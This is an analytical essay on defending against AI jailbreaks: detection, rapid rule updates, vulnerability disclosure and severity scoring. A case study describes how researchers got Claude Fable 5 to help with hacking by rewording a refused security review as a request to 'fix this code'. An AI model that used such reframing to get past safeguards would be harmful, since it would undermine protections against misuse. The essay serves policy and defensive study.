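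One company's success at blocking jailbreaks may not reduce harm by much, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable model that people can reach. Malware authors can't switch to a weaker scanner in this way if the computer they want to infect has a good one.

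### Turning a new attack into a rule

Many people can use a universal jailbreak once somebody shares it. If an expert spends seven hours on one and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. This is a serious objection to measuring safety in expert hours. Whether it defeats the case for detection depends on how quickly the provider responds. If 100 people a day use a shared jailbreak, blocking it after two days allows 200 uses, while blocking it after a month allows 3,000.

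Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe a system built for fast responses at Cisco, which sells security products to businesses. It turns reports of new attacks on language models into protection for Cisco's customers:

1. Every night, software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and scores each one for urgency.
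2. A language model drafts a report on the most urgent attacks, and a human analyst checks and corrects it.
3. If the attack has a recognizable pattern, an analyst writes a rule that matches it. The rules use YARA, a tool that malware researchers developed for identifying viruses.
4. Software tests the rule on a large collection of stored prompts, to make sure it doesn't block legitimate ones, and Cisco releases it to customers gradually.
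5. Other software uses the new technique to generate many more attacks, and Cisco retrains its learned detectors on these.

The urgency score combines four ratings, for the attack technique (T), the models it affects (M), the credibility of the source (S), and how easy the attack is to carry out (E):

`(T + 0.5 × M + S + 0.5 × E) / 3`

For example, an easy attack with ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 5 would score (5 + 2 + 3 + 2.5) / 3, or about 4.2 out of 5. If its ease rating were 1 instead of 5, it would score 3.5. Cisco can't prepare for every attack at once, so it starts with those that attackers are most likely to use.

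This is very close to what antivirus vendors do, as Swanda and colleagues point out. They say that vendors should concentrate on responding quickly because no known method can prevent new attacks with certainty. An attacker can evade the YARA rule, like any signature, by rewording the prompt. But the rule only has to work until the retrained detector is ready, which can take days or weeks because a new model may start blocking things its predecessor allowed.

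The system improves on the early antivirus firms' methods in some ways. It can generate thousands of variants of an attack without waiting for attackers to do so. Cisco also runs each new detector alongside the old one to compare their decisions before customers depend on it, and can switch back immediately if something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues had seen updates from other security vendors break customers' systems.

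Cisco's system still depends on somebody noticing an attack first. The nightly search finds published attacks, so a jailbreak that its inventor keeps secret can go unnoticed unless it appears in customers' data, which some customers don't let Cisco read. Cisco says that use by businesses has confirmed the system's effectiveness, but gives no detection rates or response times. The best evidence that this kind of updating works is still Piet and colleagues' experiment with weekly retraining, which didn't include attackers trying to evade the detector.

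OpenAI also tests each new model against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones, to check that it still blocks them. Tehabsim and colleagues found that teaching a detector to catch one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others, so these tests are more important for learned detectors than for signatures.

### Attackers who have to practise in view

Malware authors can test against scanners in private, but anyone attacking a hosted model has to send attempts to the provider, which can record them, learn from them and close the account. The provider can also update its defenses for every user at once, whereas an antivirus vendor has to deliver each update to its customers' machines.

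Anthropic's red-teaming gives a rough idea of what closing accounts could achieve. Red-teamers needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. If the classifiers had flagged half of those attempts and Anthropic had closed each account after 100 flags, the attackers would have lost 990 accounts. Real attackers would presumably be more careful, but they would also have to worry about the provider studying their failed attempts.

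Closing accounts too readily would punish innocent users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would trigger a false alarm about once every 100 days. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so a biologist could trigger several false alarms in a month. A provider therefore has to set the limit for closing accounts high enough to spare biologists or have someone review their accounts.

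A model's host can also respond less drastically. OpenAI says that Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of those accounts across conversations, which could catch some of the Mosaic Prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described. An antivirus scanner on a victim's computer usually has no comparable history of the attacker's earlier attempts.

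Attackers adapt to these defenses too. Davies says that every time defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks companies are "a long way from cracking it". Attackers can also open new accounts, steal other people's, or divide their requests among several providers. Because a provider can see its own traffic, it can make attacks harder and shorten the time they remain useful, but it can't guarantee that they will fail.

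### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these advantages after release. People run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't see their requests, ban users or fix a weakness in copies they already have. The UK institute also reports that attackers can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring model that comes with it.

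Detection is even weaker for downloaded language models than it is in antivirus. A computer's owner normally keeps the scanner on because they want it to work, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it is both owner and attacker, and has good reason to switch the detector off.

Filtering the training data remains possible, and in October 2026 the institute reported tests of it on open-weight protein models. Filtering was effective and mainly affected the intended abilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. This result may not carry over to chatbots because the models were specialized for biology, though O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models had a similar limit.

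Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's defenses can keep an ability away from attackers. In 2026, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The institute calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that defenders can use it to prepare. For example, if a hosted model becomes able to find a new type of software flaw, its provider could give trusted companies access first and use classifiers to block most other people from using it for attacks. By the institute's figures, those companies might have about half a year to find and fix such flaws before attackers could download a model equally good at finding them, with no working detector.

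## Disclosure and vulnerability databases, for software and for jailbreaks

A half-year head start is useful only if the people who find flaws report them to someone who can fix them. Software researchers argued for years over how to do that, and several jailbreak researchers now want to copy the resulting procedures.

### From secrecy to deadlines

Suppose a researcher finds a buffer overflow in a popular mail server. If she tells only the vendor, the vendor may not fix the flaw, because fixing it costs money and customers don't know they are at risk. If she publishes the details immediately, customers can protect themselves and the vendor has to respond, but attackers can use the flaw before a patch exists.

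After a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a coordination center, CERT/CC, which passed reports of software flaws to vendors in confidence. Researchers who thought vendors were ignoring these reports began publishing full details of flaws on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Scott Culp of Microsoft criticized this practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), arguing that published exploits had helped people write several recent worms.

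The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The vendor gets time to write a patch, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to finish. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch ready. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If a fix is released in that time, the team waits up to another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it.

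*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured how publicly disclosing a flaw affects how soon its vendor releases a patch. Once a flaw was public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised the daily chance of a patch from 2% to 5%, half of such flaws would be patched within about two weeks instead of five.

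Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. *A Walk through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws the team sent them under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group without a deadline, and many of the flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, so larger security teams may explain part of the improvement.

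Faster patches may not reduce harm, because attackers also read vulnerability announcements and many users are slow to install updates. But secrecy protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves, and the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied had gone on for months, on average, before the flaws were disclosed.

### A name and a score for each flaw

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Many Java programs use Log4j to keep logs. An attacker could send a server a particular string, perhaps as a username, and Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's machine and run it. Companies had to find out which of their hundreds of programs contained Log4j. They could search for one identifier, CVE-2021-44228, in scanners, news reports and suppliers' announcements.

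The CVE program, which MITRE runs with US government money, has issued such identifiers since 1999. Most flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Log4Shell scored 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account, or has to trick a user into clicking something, and on how much control the attack gives. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program without a login or a click typically scores 9.8. If the same attack requires physical access to the machine, it scores 6.8.

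The base score measures how bad an attack could be, and doesn't depend on how many people attempt it. Attackers exploit only a small minority of recorded flaws, so a company that fixes flaws in order of score will fix many that nobody exploits before it reaches some that attackers use. CISA partly addresses this by cataloguing vulnerabilities that have been exploited.

### Registers that fell behind

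NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores, weakness labels and lists of affected products to CVE records. In February 2024 it sharply reduced this work. In *The Real Danger Lurking in the NVD Backlog*, the security company VulnCheck (2024) found that by May NIST had not analyzed about 93% of the records added since the slowdown. Software that checked a company's products against those lists could therefore miss new flaws. NIST later returned to its old pace, but in March 2025 it said the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024.

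The CVE program itself, by then a quarter of a century old, nearly lost its funding soon afterward. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and some members of the program's board announced a foundation to make the program less dependent on one government.

AI has added to the strain, partly by making worthless reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, complained in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports curl received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all the reports described real vulnerabilities.

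By 2026 models were also finding many real flaws. Somebody still has to confirm each one, write a patch and persuade people to install it, so faster discovery can make those steps the bottleneck. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a US government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. According to Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, the White House launched one called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate scanning, check findings and decide what to fix first.

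### Where a jailbreak report can go

A researcher who discovers a jailbreak usually can't get a CVE number for it. The CVE program's rules, in force since August 2024, define a vulnerability mainly as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Prompt-injection flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot qualify if they let an attacker steal a company's data. Getting a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't fit this definition, because it steals no data, alters no records and leaves the service running. The rules also mention violations of a security policy, and one could argue that a provider's ban on weapons advice is such a policy, but this stretches a definition written for other problems.

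Registers for AI exist, but none has become the common reference that CVE is for software. The AI Incident Database collects cases, largely from news reports, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in models, including some that have caused no known harm.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a procedure for reporting flaws in AI models. A developer can reject a report by saying the model wasn't meant to handle such cases, so the researchers want each developer to publish a fuller statement of what its model is for. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. Organizers tried a related scheme at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The judges came from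 the institute's safety program, so the trial did not test an independent panel.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added two proposals that address jailbreaks more directly. Developers would promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every company whose models might be affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, whereas a buffer overflow in one company's mail server usually doesn't exist in its competitors' products.

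Companies had adopted little of this by August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Only OpenAI and Anthropic ran programs for reporting jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both required participants to sign agreements that barred them from discussing their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement applied even after the jailbreak was fixed. It was unclear whether participants could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

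Google excluded jailbreaks from its vulnerability program, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It referred people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asked for reports by email. Barton-Cooper says he sent a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

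Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for their developers. But the terms they object to are in the companies' own program rules. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence, but they don't show that any company acted for this reason.

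They want a third party to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company under a time limit, and let researchers publish afterward. Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has a channel for its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to share information about threats, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they use it.

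### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block many hacking tasks. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who were supposed to use it for defense.

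On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often consult the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

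The next day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable about once a minute. The script lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

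The government's stated reason was broader than the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask for its legal authority, the factual basis for this finding and its technical evaluation. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published their letter.

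David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, treated the jailbreak as the central issue. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said this was his understanding after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. According to IAPP, an unnamed White House official gave Politico a similar account and called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

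An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and didn't explain the threat. The two accounts may describe different calls, but without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic refused to fix a known problem or was asking what the problem was.

### What the researchers asked Fable to do

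Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, described a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak, meaning one that gets help with a specific task but doesn't remove the safeguards generally. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

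Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert, gave the most detailed account from outside the two companies and the government, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, in several steps and partly by hand. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a way around a safeguard.

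Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic, though she has said that the company isn't paying her. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds a detail that sounds more serious, which is that in one case Fable produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This doesn't necessarily contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack to see whether it still works. The same script can serve a defender or an attacker, depending on whose server it targets.

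Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable had found. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic has the most to gain from that conclusion, but an outsider with the report and access to the same models could check the results.

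Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument on 12 June, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They may have worried more about what someone else might extract than about what the researchers had extracted. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set.

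### The terms on which access returned

Commerce allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter cited three commitments by Anthropic:

- It would look for security risks and report them.
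- It would work with the government on how to release current and future models.
- It would disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the jailbreak required taking the models offline.

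Officials explained the reversal only briefly. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had led officials to act. The new classifier, the three commitments and protests from the security industry may all have contributed.

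Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that attackers can use foreign or open-weight models instead. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many requests the classifier wrongly blocks.

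### Filling in an entry

A jailbreak register would need at least the four things that a software vulnerability entry usually gives or links to. They might look like this for Log4Shell and for Amazon's report.

| Field | Log4Shell | Fable 5 jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected version | Log4j 2.0 to 2.14.1 | Fable 5 with the safeguards in use from 9 to 12 June |
| How to reproduce it | Make a server log a certain string | Ask for insecure code to be fixed, then build test scripts partly by hand |
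| Severity | 10 out of 10 | Disputed |
| Fix | A newer version of Log4j | A classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time |

The affected version is harder to specify for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. Anyone can download Log4j 2.14.1 and get the same program, but "Fable 5" meant one combination of model and classifiers on 12 June and another on 1 July, and outsiders can no longer test the first. A provider could solve much of this by giving every combination of model, instructions and safeguards its own version number and keeping old versions available to trusted testers. For an open-weight model, a hash of the file identifies the original exactly, but not the thousands of altered copies that people may make from it.

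Reproducing a jailbreak is also harder, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in ten attempts on average, someone who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing it fail every time. An entry should therefore include the success rate and the number of attempts. In the Fable case it would also have to record how much the researchers did by hand, since an expert may be supplying most of the skill.

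Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. A tester can see whether a Log4Shell exploit made the server run the code, but only an expert can say whether the instructions from a weapons jailbreak would work, and the register can't publish them for others to check. Standardizing the entries also doesn't settle how to define harmful help. A register could at least state who judged the answer and by what standard, and share the full text only with approved experts.

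### A severity score that depends on other models

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after Fable's return, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modeled on CVSS. The initial level depends on the total of four scores:

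- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the other three don't matter and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. Assuming no other tool could find that flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would score zero. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, is still 10.

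This makes sense for one company deciding what to fix first, because blocking Fable from doing something that eight other models will do has little effect on attackers. But if every company measures its jailbreaks against the others' models, all of them could score a dangerous ability as zero because they all provide it. FAR.AI's tests found far more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Fable 5, so a weakly protected model could make jailbreaks of better-protected ones look harmless. A government would also want to know how dangerous an ability is in itself, so the register could record a score for that alongside the relative one.

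The draft covers only hacking. Its capability scores would have to be rebuilt for biology, where testers can't safely try the result against a practice target.

### What it means to have fixed a jailbreak

A software patch can fail too. The first one for Log4Shell was incomplete, and the developers released another within days. But once they had corrected the code, the old attack string stopped working, and a company could check whether it had the corrected version.

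The fix for Fable blocks one technique most of the time. If 1% of attempts got past the classifier and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The block rate also doesn't measure whether a request can get the same help with a different technique. A database entry should record the success rate before and after the fix, the variants tested, and the increase in false alarms.

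Moussouris goes further and argues that nobody can meaningfully fix this behaviour, because any model that repairs insecure code can also reveal where it was insecure. If she is right, "fixed" would be the wrong word even if the classifier blocked the behaviour 100% of the time, because it would have done so by removing a useful ability. Software registers can mark entries as disputed, and a jailbreak register would probably need to do so more often.

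Deadlines also need adjusting. Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, publishing it once one company has fixed it would expose the other four. There may never be a safe date to publish a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because old copies stay in use. A register could still publish that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is and which models it affects, without giving the prompt.

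### What a procedure would have changed in June

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have sent Anthropic a written report, perhaps with a copy to CAISI. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. A neutral tester could have tried the same prompts on other models and might have learned within days whether they worked there too. Officials could still have restricted access in the meantime, but they would have had a reason to decide how long the restrictions should last.

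A severity scale would also have narrowed the argument. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the capability gain was about zero and the jailbreak would have started at CJS-0. Officials would have had to dispute the tests or explain why the result understated the danger. The draft lets assessors raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch. Officials could have used Moussouris's claim that the behaviour can't be fixed to argue for a higher level, though she drew the opposite conclusion from it.

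The grade would have carried little weight if Anthropic had assigned it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent body to grade jailbreaks, or at least an appeal to an outside expert. Even then, the scale rates only demonstrated techniques. It can't be used to predict how likely the next one is to unlock everything Mythos can do, which may have been what officials feared.

Some of the White House's reported motives had little to do with the jailbreak's severity. According to a Semafor report relayed by Tom's Hardware, a source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the administration was motivated by national security or by hostility toward Anthropic, which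 was also suing the Pentagon. No public evidence supports any of these claims, but if either motive was real, agreement on the jailbreak's severity might not have kept the models online.

A voluntary scale also wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, which can still reimpose the controls. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could require officials to publish a technical evaluation within a fixed time, much as a disclosure deadline pressures a vendor.

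The suspension did lead to one improvement in reporting. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this channel markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can also warn other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.
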